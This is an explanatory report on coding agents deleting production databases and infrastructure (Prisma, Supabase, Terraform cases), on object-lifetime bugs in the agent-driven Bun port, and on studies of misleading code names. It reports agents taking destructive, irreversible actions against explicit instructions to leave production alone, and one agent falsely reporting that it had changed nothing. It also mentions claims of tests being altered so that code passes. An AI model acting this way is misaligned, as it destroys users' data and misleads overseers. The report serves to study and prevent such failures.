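Some commenters put more of the responsibility on PocketOS. In *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, the forum thread sungkhum started about the incident, one reply says that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. A reader of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent run `volumeDelete` at all. Crane says he didn't know the token allowed it. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* quotes someone defending the customer by asking whether a driver is at fault when the airbags he paid for turn out not to exist.

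The sceptics have a stronger case on backups. PocketOS could have kept a recent copy of its database with another provider, which would have protected it against mistakes by employees as well as agents. Railway's documentation gave it a reason to do so, but Crane did not know that the backups were on the same volume, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society.

Crane's demand for a confirmation step is also hard to meet, because an agent calling an API can supply the name of a volume or the word DELETE as easily as it supplied the ID. He therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete, such as a text message to a person. This would work only if the agent had no access to the person's messages and the message identified the volume as production. It would also interrupt every script that routinely deletes volumes. Railway instead chose a 48-hour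 delay, which lets those scripts run but helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time.

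## Database and infrastructure commands run against live systems

The request that deleted PocketOS's volume contained the volume's ID, but commands for databases and cloud infrastructure often get their target from outside the command, such as from a connection setting or a stored record. The same command can therefore act on test data in one folder and on customers' data in another. In 2026, two developers lost live databases because Claude Code ran a routine command while the setting or the record pointed to production.

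### How Prisma chooses a database

The Prisma toolkit connects JavaScript and TypeScript programs to a database. Developers use a schema file to describe the tables they want. When the schema changes, Prisma writes a migration, a file of commands that make the same change in a database. Running all of a project's migrations in order on an empty database should produce the tables in the current schema.

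Prisma's *migrate*, a page of its documentation, groups the commands by where developers should use them:

| Command | Meant for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `migrate dev` | Development | Creates a migration from schema changes and applies it |
| `migrate reset` | Development | Deletes all data, then rebuilds the tables from the migrations |
| `migrate deploy` | Production and staging | Applies migrations that the database has not yet had |
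| `migrate status` | Production and staging | Reports which migrations the database has had |
| `migrate resolve` | Production and staging | Sorts out problems such as a failed migration |
| `migrate diff` | Any stage | Compares two schemas |

The middle column is advice to the developer. According to Prisma's *reset*, the reset command takes the database's address from the project's configuration file. In the configuration that Prisma generates for a new project, the address comes from a variable called `DATABASE_URL`, which developers usually keep in a file named `.env`:

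`DATABASE_URL="postgresql://user:password@localhost:5432/mydb"`

Here `localhost` is the developer's own computer. Suppose a developer puts in the production server's address to investigate a bug and forgets to change it back. The next `prisma migrate reset` then empties production, although the command is the same as it was the day before. Reading `.env` first may not be enough, because by default a value already set in the shell takes precedence over the one in the file. In the usual notation:

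{`DATABASE_URL` leads to a database whose data nobody needs} `prisma migrate reset` {the database has the tables from the migrations and none of its old data}

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) mentions an agent that dropped 87 tables after a request about a single field. The project's `.env` pointed at production, and Prisma didn't check for this.

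Prisma's `reset` command asks for confirmation unless it is run with `--force`. Newer versions of Prisma block `reset --force` when they detect a coding agent. The agent must then explain the command to the user, find out whether the database is for development or production, and ask for consent. Once the user agrees, the agent itself sets the variable that unlocks the command.

### Production used as a shadow database

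On 28 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 erased the live database of a developer's personal website without using `reset`. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) quotes the start of the developer's Reddit post about the loss, where the developer complains that Claude Code wiped everything within ten minutes. The technical details are second-hand, and most come from Antipov's (2026) report on the Russian site SecurityLab, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*.

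The database was hosted on Supabase. The developer had connected the agent directly to it and allowed the agent to explore the code, run commands and fix schema problems. After some other Prisma commands, the agent ran `prisma migrate diff` with the production database's address in the `--shadow-database-url` option.

`migrate diff` compares two descriptions of a database's tables. If one of them is a folder of migrations, Prisma has to run the migrations to find out what tables they produce. Prisma's *About the shadow database* explains that it does this in a second, temporary database, the shadow database. The procedure is roughly:

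1. Empty the shadow database.
2. Run all the migrations in it.
3. Read off the resulting tables.
4. Compare them with the other description.

Prisma usually creates and deletes the shadow database automatically. On hosting services that don't allow this, the developer has to create one and supply its address.

The agent had supplied the production database's address, so the first step emptied that database and the second rebuilt it from an out-of-date folder of migrations. All 22 tables lost their contents, including users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables, for blog posts and API keys, disappeared because the old migrations didn't include them.

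The command therefore needed this condition:

{nobody needs the data in the shadow database} `prisma migrate diff` {Prisma has reported the differences and rebuilt the shadow database}

Prisma's documentation warns developers not to use the same address for the main database and the shadow database, because this might delete all their data. But a project that followed this advice would still lose its production data if it used a local database as its main database and the production database as its shadow.

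### Did the agent mistake production for a test database?

Antipov writes that the agent mistook the production database for a temporary environment. The command alone is equally consistent with the agent knowing the database was production but thinking that a comparison would only read it.

An earlier incident makes the second explanation plausible. In Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe*, published on 10 July 2026, a company that makes blogging software describes how Claude Code wiped its own production database with this command:

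`npx prisma migrate diff --from-migrations prisma/migrations --to-url "$PROD" --shadow-database-url "$PROD"`

The variable's name suggests that the agent knew which database it was using. Wisp found the agent's messages in the session log that Claude Code keeps on the developer's computer. Seconds before running the command, the agent had written, "Read-only checks only: no edits, no writes." Immediately afterwards, it reported that production was healthy and that it had changed nothing. The first new account in the emptied database appeared 72 seconds after the command.

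This agent stated its intention before the call but did not mention a deletion, whereas the PocketOS agent explained its actions only after the damage was done.

The command compared the migrations with production, which may also explain the agent's clean report afterwards. If Prisma ran the migrations first, it had just rebuilt production from them, so the comparison would have found little or no difference and suggested that nothing was wrong.

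Wisp's *How to Give Claude Code Production Access Without Destroying Your Database* points out that the word "diff" implies a comparison. The name can mislead people too. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, a post on Railway's forum, azarapersi reports making the same mistake with a live business's database and doesn't mention an agent. An automated reply from Railway said it could not restore the data.

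The two explanations have different remedies. Clearly labelling the database as production would help an agent that had mistaken it for a test copy. Wisp's agent already had such a label in its command and needed to know what Prisma does to a shadow database. Only the session log could show which kind of mistake the July agent made.

### Approval, recovery and blame in the Supabase case

In Antipov's account, the developer had already given the agent permission to run commands and did not approve this one separately. Prisma gave no warning because, as Madden acknowledges, it wipes a shadow database without asking. The agent noticed the damage within minutes and wrote that it had to stop and check. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

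Direct access to production made the loss possible, but the agent chose to use production as the shadow database, so on the available accounts its inference was the more immediate cause. The developer's setup played a larger part in the case of the 87 tables, because `.env` pointed at production before the agent ran anything. Madden suggests, however, that the agent also overrode a warning.

Madden blames the tools for such losses. Prisma 8, the version he is promoting, has no reset command and no shadow database. It also stores a marker in each database that records its current schema version, and a migration runs only if the marker matches its starting point. Madden claims that this stops a migration sent to the wrong address, but the marker does not distinguish a test database from a production database when both are at the same version, as they can be just before a developer tries out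 a new migration.

### Terraform's state file

Terraform is a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources, such as servers and databases, to match a set of configuration files. The configuration gives each resource a name, and a separate state file records which real resource each name refers to. Terraform doesn't search the cloud account for resources that match the configuration, so it plans as if any resource missing from the state file doesn't exist.

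Suppose a website has one database and one server, which its Terraform configuration calls `db` and `web`. The real resources are `db-111` and `srv-222`. Their owner, Maria, copies the configuration to a new laptop but leaves the state file on the old one. When she runs `terraform apply` to carry out the configuration, Terraform creates a second database, `db-333`, and a second server, `srv-444`, and records them in a new state file. The website continues to run on the original pair.

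Maria now wants to remove the duplicates. `terraform destroy` deletes every resource in the state file, so the result depends on which file is in the folder:

| State file in the folder | `terraform plan` proposes | `terraform destroy` deletes |
|---|---|---|
| None | Creating `db` and `web` | Nothing |
| The new one, with `db-333` and `srv-444` | No changes | The duplicates |
| The old one, with `db-111` and `srv-222` | No changes | The live database and server |

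If Maria copies the old state file into the folder before running `destroy`, she deletes her website. The duplicates survive, and no state file in the folder lists them any more. The condition she needed was:

{the state file lists the duplicates and nothing else} `terraform destroy` {the duplicates are gone and the website still works}

The configuration and the names `db` and `web` are identical in the last two rows, and only the identifiers differ. `terraform plan`, which shows what `apply` would change, also produces the same result in both if the live resources still match the configuration. `terraform destroy` lists what it will delete and, unless automatic approval is on, asks for confirmation, but the list would warn Maria only if she knew that `db-111` was the live database.

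A state file from an unrelated system is dangerous even without `destroy`. If it lists a billing server that the website's configuration doesn't mention, `terraform apply` proposes to delete that server, because Terraform is designed to remove resources that are in the state file but not in the configuration.

### The DataTalks.Club teardown

Alexey Grigorev lost his production systems in much the same way as Maria. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning and keeps students' work on a platform managed with Terraform. On 26 February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The details come from Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, and from an interview with him, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*:

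1. Claude advised him to create a separate Terraform project for the new website. He added it to the course platform's project instead, to save perhaps $5–10 a month.
2. He was working on a new laptop. He thought the state file was in online storage, but it was on his old computer.
3. Terraform proposed to create about a hundred resources, although he expected five or six. Claude Code was running without permission checks and began creating them before he could react.
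4. He stopped it and asked why there were so many. Claude explained that Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure.
5. He told Claude to delete only the new resources, leave production alone and show him the list first. Claude began deleting them with AWS's own command-line tool.
6. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the old Terraform folder to the new laptop and pointed Claude to it, so that it could compare the new resources with the old ones. Claude unpacked the archive into the working folder, which replaced the new state file with the production one.
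7. Claude then suggested `terraform destroy`. It argued that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them through Terraform would be cleaner and simpler.

Grigorev thought this made sense. He writes in his post that he didn't stop the command, and in the interview he describes agreeing to it. The command deleted the platform's network, servers and database. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

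Claude's argument for `destroy` would have been right before it unpacked the archive, when the state file listed only the resources Terraform had just created, as in the second row of Maria's table. Unpacking the archive made the argument false, and Claude did not account for this in the reason it gave.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* says instead that Claude followed the newly supplied state file and destroyed everything to set it up correctly. Claude's message, as Grigorev quotes it, doesn't support this, because it proposed an easier way to finish the clean-up.

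### What Grigorev approved

The long list of new resources was a warning that the state file was missing, and Grigorev acted on it. He reports no such warning when the state file was replaced. He approved `terraform destroy` believing it would delete only the duplicates, and he hadn't noticed that Claude had unpacked the archive.

Claude was better placed to notice. It had unpacked the files itself, so its prompt should have contained the command, unless Claude Code had already summarised that part of the conversation. It had also been explicitly told to leave production alone. As with the deletion through junctions, following that instruction required knowing another fact, in this case that the state file now described production. Listing the resources in the state file would have shown this. Grigorev had asked to see a list before the earlier deletions, but neither account mentions one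 before `destroy`.

Fortune (2026) instead traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but `terraform destroy` would still have been safe with the state file Terraform created on that laptop. Financial Express' *‘Prompt like a 6-year-old’* quotes startup founder Varunram Ganesh, who mocked Grigorev for telling Claude to destroy his Terraform setup and being surprised when it did. According to Grigorev, Claude was the one who suggested destroying it.

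Grigorev blames his own process, not Claude. He says he relied too heavily on the agent and mentioned the archive before checking that the clean-up had finished. He also says that, working by hand, he would never have unpacked the production state into that folder and then run `destroy`, because he knows what that does. This suggests that Claude's inference was the more immediate cause. The error did so much damage because his test and production systems shared one state file and nothing protected the database from deletion.

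### Recovering the platform

Grigorev expected to restore the previous night's backup, but the automatic backups had disappeared along with the database. He paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support team found a snapshot that he could not see in his account. AWS restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The restored database contained all the homework, and one table had 1,943,200 rows.

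While waiting for AWS to restore the data, Grigorev had moved the state file to Amazon's online storage so that every computer uses the same record. This prevents the accident with the new laptop, but running `terraform destroy` in that project from any computer with access now acts on the live platform. He therefore also gave the second website its own Terraform project and began storing backups that remain if the database is deleted. He turned on deletion protection in AWS, which blocks deletion of the database whatever the state file contains. Anyone with enough permissions, including an agent, can still turn this protection off.

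## Clean-up functions that are valid only at one stage of an object's life

Before running `terraform destroy`, Claude could have listed the contents of one file and seen what the command would delete. Clean-up functions inside a program are often harder to check. They give back something the program has been using, such as memory, an open file, a network connection or a subscription to updates. They usually have short names like `release`, `close`, `unsubscribe` or `destroy`, and often take only the object as an argument. Whether a call is right depends on which code is responsible for the object, what has already run and what will run later.

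A memory leak occurs when a program never releases some memory it no longer needs. A use-after-free occurs when a program uses memory it has already released, and a double free occurs when it releases the same memory twice. The last two can crash the program or corrupt unrelated data, because the released memory may already hold something else.

### Why the name is not enough

Suppose that an agent notices that a function never closes its network connection, and adds the last line:

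```python
def send_report(conn, report):
    conn.send(report)
    conn.close()
```

The effect depends on the code that calls `send_report`:

| What the caller does | Effect of the added line |
|---|---|
| Opens a connection for one report and never closes it | Fixes a leak |
| Sends ten reports over one connection | The second report fails |
| Closes the connection itself afterwards | Closes it twice |

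An object's owner is the part of a program responsible for releasing it. The signature of `send_report` doesn't show whether the function owns `conn`, so the agent has to read the callers.

Closing something twice is harmless in some libraries and dangerous in others:

| Call | What a second call does |
|---|---|
| `close()` on a Java file stream | Nothing |
| `close(5)` in C, where 5 is the number of an open file | Returns an error, or closes a different file |
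| `free(p)` in C | Anything, including a crash much later |
| `release()` on a reference-counted object | Gives up a reference that belongs to another user |

The second row is possible because the operating system reuses file numbers. After the first `close(5)`, another part of the program may open a file and receive the number 5, and the second `close(5)` then closes that file.

A reference-counted object keeps a count of its users. Each user calls `release()` when it has finished, and the object is destroyed when the count reaches zero. An extra `release()` can therefore destroy the object while other code is still using it, and a missing one prevents it from ever being destroyed.

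In the usual notation, for an object with a single owner:

{the caller owns `x`, nobody has released it, and nobody will use it again} `release(x)` {the resource is available for reuse}

The last condition depends on what happens after the call, so the agent can't verify it from the code above the call. A typestate can record that `x` is now closed, but the agent also has to find every other variable that refers to the same object and check whether later code uses any of them. If it does, `release` still works as documented, and the failure appears at the later use, possibly in another file.

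### Memory in a Linux driver

A driver is the part of an operating system that controls a particular kind of device. A Linux driver that allocates memory with `kzalloc` must later free it with `kfree`. If the driver uses `devm_kzalloc` instead, the memory is tied to the device. *Devres*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the kernel frees such managed resources automatically if the driver's initialisation fails halfway or when the device is detached.

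This example is based on the one in the documentation, with an unnecessary `kfree` added at the end:

```c
static int my_init_one(struct device *dev)
{
    struct mydev *d = devm_kzalloc(dev, sizeof(*d), GFP_KERNEL);
    if (!d)
        return -ENOMEM;
    dev_set_drvdata(dev, d);
    return 0;
}

static void my_remove_one(struct device *dev)
{
    struct mydev *d = dev_get_drvdata(dev);
    shut_down_hardware(d);
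    kfree(d);
}
```

When the device is removed, the kernel runs `my_remove_one`, which frees `d`. The kernel then goes through its own list of the device's managed memory and frees `d` again. Setting `d` to null after the `kfree`, a common precaution against double frees, would not help because the kernel's list has its own record of the memory. A driver that needs to free the memory early can call `devm_kfree`, which also removes the memory from the list.

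If the first function had used `kzalloc`, the `kfree` would have been required. An agent that reads only `my_remove_one` can't tell which case applies, because the `devm_` prefix is in another function. The kernel's source includes a script that searches for this mistake. According to the comments in the copy hosted by DragonOS, the script has to connect the two functions by comparing the text of their arguments, which can produce false alarms.

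An agent could also make the opposite mistake of using `devm_kzalloc` for memory that the driver still needs after the device is gone. Suppose a program has a camera open when somebody unplugs it. The kernel detaches the driver and frees its managed memory. When the program later closes the camera, the driver's closing function may read `d` after it has been freed. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) describe managed allocation as safe for resources that nobody may touch after the driver is detached, such as access to the device's registers. Memory that an open file still refers to doesn't meet that condition.

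So replacing every `kzalloc` with `devm_kzalloc` would remove the need for `kfree`, but could turn a correct driver into one with a use-after-free.

### A screen change in an Android app

Android apps can divide a screen into parts called fragments. To replace one fragment with another, the app describes the change in a transaction and commits it. This function shows a receipt when a server confirms a payment:

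```kotlin
fun onPaymentConfirmed(payment: Payment) {
    supportFragmentManager.beginTransaction()
        .replace(R.id.container, ReceiptFragment.newInstance(payment.id))
        .commit()
}
```

When the user leaves the app, Android saves a description of the screen. If Android later closes the app to free memory, it rebuilds the screen from this description when the user returns. A change committed after the save would be missing from the description, so `commit()` raises an error.

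The function works if the user keeps the app open while waiting for the confirmation, so a test that does the same will pass. But if the user switches to a banking app to approve the payment, Android saves the screen's state, and the call to `commit()` crashes the app when the confirmation arrives.

Unlike the double free in the driver, this mistake immediately produces an error that identifies the cause. The error is easy to suppress, however, because Android's `commitAllowingStateLoss()` makes the same change without raising it. As the function's name indicates, the change can be lost, so the receipt may be missing if Android closes the app before the user returns. That would be acceptable for a loading animation, but perhaps not for proof of payment. An agent trying only to stop the crash could switch to this function and report success. A better repair would record the confirmation and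 show the receipt once the user is back.

### The port of Bun from Zig to Rust

The best-documented case of agents handling object lifetimes on a large scale is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. In May 2026, Claude agents translated it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The main account is *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) by Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his figures come from an interested party.

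Sumner wanted to stop recurring lifetime errors in the Zig version. One bug caused a use-after-free when a program reset a compression stream while a write to it was still in progress. Another, a reference-counting mistake, kept file watchers in memory forever after the program had closed them. People may not have written all of this code by hand. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Piirainen quotes Sumner as saying in August 2026 that six months earlier, most proposed changes to Bun had come from people prompting Claude.

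The original had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Up to about 64 agents, running a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, translated it in 11 days. Sumner told them to stay close to the original code and leave the tidying for later.

The agents soon interfered with each other's work. Several were working in the same folder when one ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes. Another ran `git stash pop`, which restores the most recently stashed changes, and a hard reset followed. These are ordinary commands for a programmer working alone. Sumner banned them and split the agents among four copies of the code, with 16 agents still sharing each copy.

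### How clean-up differs between Zig and Rust

In Zig, programmers write clean-up calls themselves. By convention, a type has a function called `deinit` that frees whatever the object owns, and the keyword `defer` postpones a call until the surrounding block ends. Sumner gives this example, in which the program holds a JavaScript buffer in place while using it and then lets it go:

```zig
const bytes: ArrayBuffer = try .fromPinned(global, value);
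defer bytes.unpin();
```

Every piece of code that holds a buffer this way needs its own `defer` line. In Rust, the author of the type writes the clean-up once, in a function called `drop`. The compiler inserts a call to `drop` wherever the owner of such an object goes out of scope, usually at the end of a block.

| | Zig | Rust |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clean-up | A call that the programmer writes | The end of the owner's scope |
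| If the programmer writes nothing | The object stays in memory | Rust cleans up the object |
| A typical mistake | Forgetting the call, or making it twice when handling an error | Letting Rust clean up an object that a C library still uses |

A literal translation from Zig to Rust can destroy an object too early. A Zig function may hand an object to a C library and deliberately leave out the clean-up, because the library will need the object later. In Rust, the same code destroys the object automatically at the end of the block.

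If an agent translates `defer x.deinit()` into Rust word for word and the Rust type also frees the same memory in `drop`, the program frees that memory twice.

Before the translation began, Claude agents went through Bun's data structures and proposed a lifetime for each field that would be complicated to express in Rust. Other agents reviewed the proposals, and the results went into `LIFETIMES.tsv` for the translating agents to follow.

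### The pipe that Rust freed too early

Bun uses pipes to exchange data with other programs that it starts. On Windows, it closes them through a C library called libuv. One agent produced this code, which Sumner shows in shortened form:

```rust
StdioResult::Buffer(mut pipe) => {
    pipe.close(Subprocess::on_pipe_close)
}
```

It compiled, but would have failed as follows:

1. `pipe.close` asks libuv to close the pipe. libuv notes the pipe's address and returns at once, before it has finished.
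2. The block ends. Rust sees that the owner of `pipe` has gone out of scope and frees the memory.
3. libuv continues closing the pipe and uses the freed memory.
4. libuv calls `on_pipe_close`, which frees the memory a second time.

The condition that failed was:

{the pipe stays in memory until libuv calls `on_pipe_close`} `pipe.close(on_pipe_close)` {the pipe is closed and its memory is free}

A table of who owns what would not alone have prevented this error, because the agent also had to know that `close` returns before it has finished. That is not apparent from the function's name or the call.

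A second Claude found the error before the code was merged into Bun's main version. This reviewer saw only the changed code, without the first agent's reasoning, and was told to assume that the code was wrong. The fix was `Box::leak(pipe).close(...)`. `Box::leak` stops Rust from freeing the memory automatically, so only `on_pipe_close` frees it. Out of context, a call named `leak` looks like a bug, and an agent that later removed it to fix a memory leak would bring back the double free.

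Sumner describes this as one of many bugs the reviewing agents caught, but he doesn't say how many there were or how many involved lifetimes.

### The path that outlived its text

Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026, after Bun's full test suite had passed on every platform. By 16 May, Hacker News users were discussing a bug report about a type called `PathString`. Random Chaos' *Bun's Rust rewrite ships undefined behavior, fails basic Miri checks* describes the report's demonstration, which creates a `PathString` from some text, frees the text, and then gets a reference to the `PathString`'s contents. That reference points to freed memory.

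The Rust compiler normally rejects such a program because it checks that no reference outlives the data it refers to. But the `unsafe` keyword allows operations that the compiler can't check, such as using a raw memory address from a C library. `PathString` contained an `unsafe` block that turned an address back into a reference without recording how long the text would last. Code that called `PathString` didn't need the `unsafe` keyword, so it looked as if the compiler had checked it.

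According to *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), the proposed fix marked the function that creates a `PathString` as `unsafe`. Every caller would then have to write `unsafe` too, and so accept responsibility for keeping the text in memory, though this wouldn't prevent the error. The function's signature would show that a semantic precondition exists, but an agent would still have to find out what it is.

The report demonstrated the mistake with a program written specifically to trigger it. This showed that the mistake was possible, but not that Bun made it anywhere. The episode still weakens one argument for the port, that Rust turns these errors into compiler errors, because this is true only if the code's `unsafe` parts are correct. Sumner reported in July that about 4% of Bun's Rust code was inside `unsafe` blocks, most of them a single line dealing with C or C++.

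The demonstration used Miri, a tool that runs Rust code and detects errors such as use-after-free. Bun's developers soon adopted it. *Bun gains Miri, fixes install dedupe, and tightens UB* (2026), a summary of changes from 17 May, describes a new command that runs Miri on selected parts of Bun written purely in Rust. The same change fixed the `HiveArray` type, which had broken Rust's rules on when two references may point to the same memory.

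### How many lifetime errors reached users

Nobody has published that number. In July, Sumner counted 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked in the Zig version and failed in the Rust version, and wrote that all had been fixed. He describes four, none of which is a lifetime error.

He attributes most of the 19 to code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one, the Zig code called a function inside `assert(...)`, which always evaluates its argument. The agent translated this as `debug_assert!(...)`, but Rust removes that check, and any function call inside it, from the version users receive. The function added a file to a list used for reloading web pages, so reloading broke for some users but still worked in the developers' own builds.

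Bun 1.4, the first public release of the port, came out on 20 August, but some people had been using the port since June. Sumner says that Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since version 2.1.181, released on 17 June. Willison (2026) searched his copy of Claude Code and found the Bun version number 1.4.0 when the newest public release was 1.3.14.

Later releases don't settle the question. Sumner's notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) and *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) report 202 and 166 fixed issues, without counting how many came from the port. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 mention a lifetime error, a rare crash after the garbage collector removed an object that optimised code still relied on. But this error probably came from the JavaScript engine, which was already written in C++ and was not part of the port.

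Passing the tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reports complaints that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were finding bugs absent from the Zig version. Sumner writes that no tests were skipped or deleted, but that doesn't rule out changes. There can be innocent reasons to change a test; one failed because it required a parser to run out of memory on nested calls, and the Rust parser used less memory. Still, the `PathString` report came after the whole suite had passed.

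### Did Rust fix the old errors?

Sumner reports that version 1.4.0 fixes 128 bugs that he could reproduce in the last Zig version, from memory leaks and crashes to help text in the wrong colour. His clearest measurement is of a leak in `Bun.build`, a function that combines a project's files. When he ran the function 2,000 times in one process, memory use reached 6,745 MB in the old version and 609 MB in the new one, where it nearly stopped growing after the first thousand runs.

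Automatic clean-up was not the only cause, because the team had also improved its tools for finding leaks. But Sumner says an earlier attempt to fix this leak in Zig was never merged, partly because without `drop` it was harder to be confident that the change was right.

Kelley (2026) created Zig, so he too has an interest in the matter. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, he blames the quality of Bun's code rather than the language. Sumner partly agrees. He writes that other Zig projects don't have these bugs, and that Bun's difficulty comes from combining JavaScript's automatic memory management with manual management.

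The port is evidence that automatic clean-up removes one kind of agent error and adds another. An agent writing Rust doesn't need to remember a `defer` line on a rarely used error path, but it does need to stop the clean-up when a C library still needs the object. If it forgets, the code contains no suspicious line for a reviewer to notice.

### What is known about how often this happens

There seems to be no published rate of lifecycle errors for current coding agents. Sumner's figures work out to one known regression per 41,000 lines of Rust, but this isn't the agents' error rate because it excludes errors that the reviewing agents and tests caught, and any that remain undiscovered. The project also had at least two reviewers for each author and more than a million checks in its test suite, and most agents don't work under those conditions.

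Translating code may be easier than ordinary work because the agents had a working original that showed where each clean-up belonged, which an agent writing a new feature doesn't have. It may also be harder, since they had to convert between two systems of clean-up throughout the code, while an ordinary edit stays within one.

Well-documented examples from other large projects are scarce. Reference-count errors are a familiar problem in the Linux kernel, but a patch counts as evidence here only if a reviewer found the error and there is a reliable record that a model wrote the code.

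Bun's commit history could provide a better estimate. The title of the commit that repaired the pipe describes it as a fix from a review that avoids a use-after-free and a double free. Somebody could search the port's 6,502 commits for similar titles and compare the number of repairs with the number of clean-up calls that the agents translated. The result would be a minimum, since it would include only errors that a reviewer found and that a commit title described.

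## Experiments that change names and leave behaviour the same

Wisp's agent, which emptied a database with `prisma migrate diff`, may have judged the command by its name. One incident isn't enough to tell, because the agent may have had other reasons to think the command was safe. Researchers can test the idea more directly by changing the names in a program but not its behaviour. If a model works out the behaviour from the code, its answers should stay the same.

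### Swapped Python functions in 2023

An early test used a quirk of Python, which lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. Normally `len` returns the length of something and `print` displays it. After this line, each name does the other's job:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, put a swap of this kind above each of 1,000 functions from public code. They compared two ways of finishing each function, one that took the swap into account and one that ignored it. The text-completion models always assigned a higher probability to the version that ignored the swap. In some model families, this bias towards the wrong version was stronger in larger models.

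The chat models of the time didn't report such probabilities, so the researchers showed them both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, and two Claude models were right 10–18% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

The models had the information they needed, because the swap was in the prompt. But few programmers ever write such a line, and all of these models are now obsolete.

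### Similar, neutral and misleading names

A more natural test appeared in September 2026. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a framework called Face/Off, which renames the functions, parameters and variables that a piece of code defines for itself. It changes every occurrence of a name consistently, so the code runs as before. For example, this function adds up a list of numbers:

```python
def total(prices):
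    result = 0
    for p in prices:
        result = result + p
    return result
```

The framework uses three kinds of replacement, which could change the first line like this:

| Names | First line of the function |
|---|---|
| Original | `def total(prices)` |
| Similar | `def sum_up(costs)` |
| Neutral | `def func0(para0)` |
| Misleading | `def find_largest(temperatures)` |

The misleading names come from another piece of code, which Face/Off picks at random.

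In one test, GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a description matched the code. It was right 88.26% of the time with the original names, 84.65% with similar ones, 79.73% with neutral ones and 67.89% with misleading ones. The drop alone doesn't show that the model relied on the misleading names. It might only reflect the loss of the helpful ones.

Shen and colleagues therefore offered the models two descriptions, the correct one and the one belonging to the code that had supplied the misleading names. The models chose the correct description this often:

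| Model | Original names | Neutral names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84% | 81.35% | 52.39% |
| LLaMA3 70B | 98.63% | 98.63% | 73.27% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98% | 98.63% | 78.66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98% | 98.98% | 76.11% |

With neutral names, the last three models did about as well as before, so they could recognise the code without its original names. With misleading names, they chose the wrong description for 21–27% of the same code. GPT-3.5-turbo did little better than guessing.

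Misleading names also affected the code that models wrote. In one example, the original function calculates the mean absolute deviation of some numbers, which is their average distance from the mean. After renaming, it began like this:

```python
def even_odd_count(num):
    even_count = sum(num) / len(num)
```

The second line still calculates a mean, but GPT-3.5-turbo continued by counting the even and odd numbers. Shen and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the effect, but the effect also appears in the overall results. GPT-4o-mini completed 88.19% of functions correctly with the original names and 73.22% with misleading ones. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 fell from 86.22% to 57.48%, although it did slightly better with neutral names than with the originals.

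### Which names matter, and when

A function's name seems to matter more than the names inside it. When Shen and colleagues changed a single name, the models' summaries of the code worsened most if it was the function's own name, even though that name appeared only 1.1 times on average, compared with about three times for each parameter. The researchers don't claim that being a function name causes the difference, since function names also tend to describe the code as a whole.

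The names changed so far belonged to things defined in code the model could see. Coding agents often call functions defined elsewhere, and another part of the study comes closer to that situation. It renamed outside functions by adding a line such as `f1 = send_invoice` and using `f1` from then on. Because an added line can itself confuse a model, the study compared this code with code containing a similar but useless line. The new names lowered accuracy on the matching test by a further 2–4 points. The original name still appeared once, in the added line, and the effect might have been larger without it.

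The researchers also tested a case where names should hardly matter. They selected 317 variables whose types were clear from nearby code and asked three models for the type of each. If a program contains `x = {}`, for instance, `x` is a dictionary whatever its name. Replacing the original names with neutral or misleading ones changed accuracy by −3.2 to +2.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini scored higher with misleading names (84.9%) than with the originals (82.6%).

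This suggests that models rely less on a name when a nearby line gives the answer. But unlike the main tests, the control changed only one name at a time, and many of its questions were easy. These differences may partly explain the smaller effect.

Shen and colleagues warned models that someone might have altered the names, showed them examples, and told them to replace the names with neutral ones before answering. Some scores improved, but none of these measures eliminated the gap in scores between original and misleading names.

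All the large models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, the kind that works through a problem at length before answering. They also had no tools for opening other files or running the code.

### Reasoning models and students

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, did test reasoning models and compared them with people. The task was to predict exactly what a short function would return for a given input. The human results came from an earlier experiment with 50 computer science undergraduates, and the models received the same 20 functions in Python and JavaScript. These are the proportions of correct answers:

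| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

The two models in the table were the strongest in the study. As in Face/Off's test with two descriptions, they did well without informative names but worse with misleading ones. Most of the first model's loss was in JavaScript, where its score fell from 58% to 38%, compared with a fall from 70% to 65% in Python.

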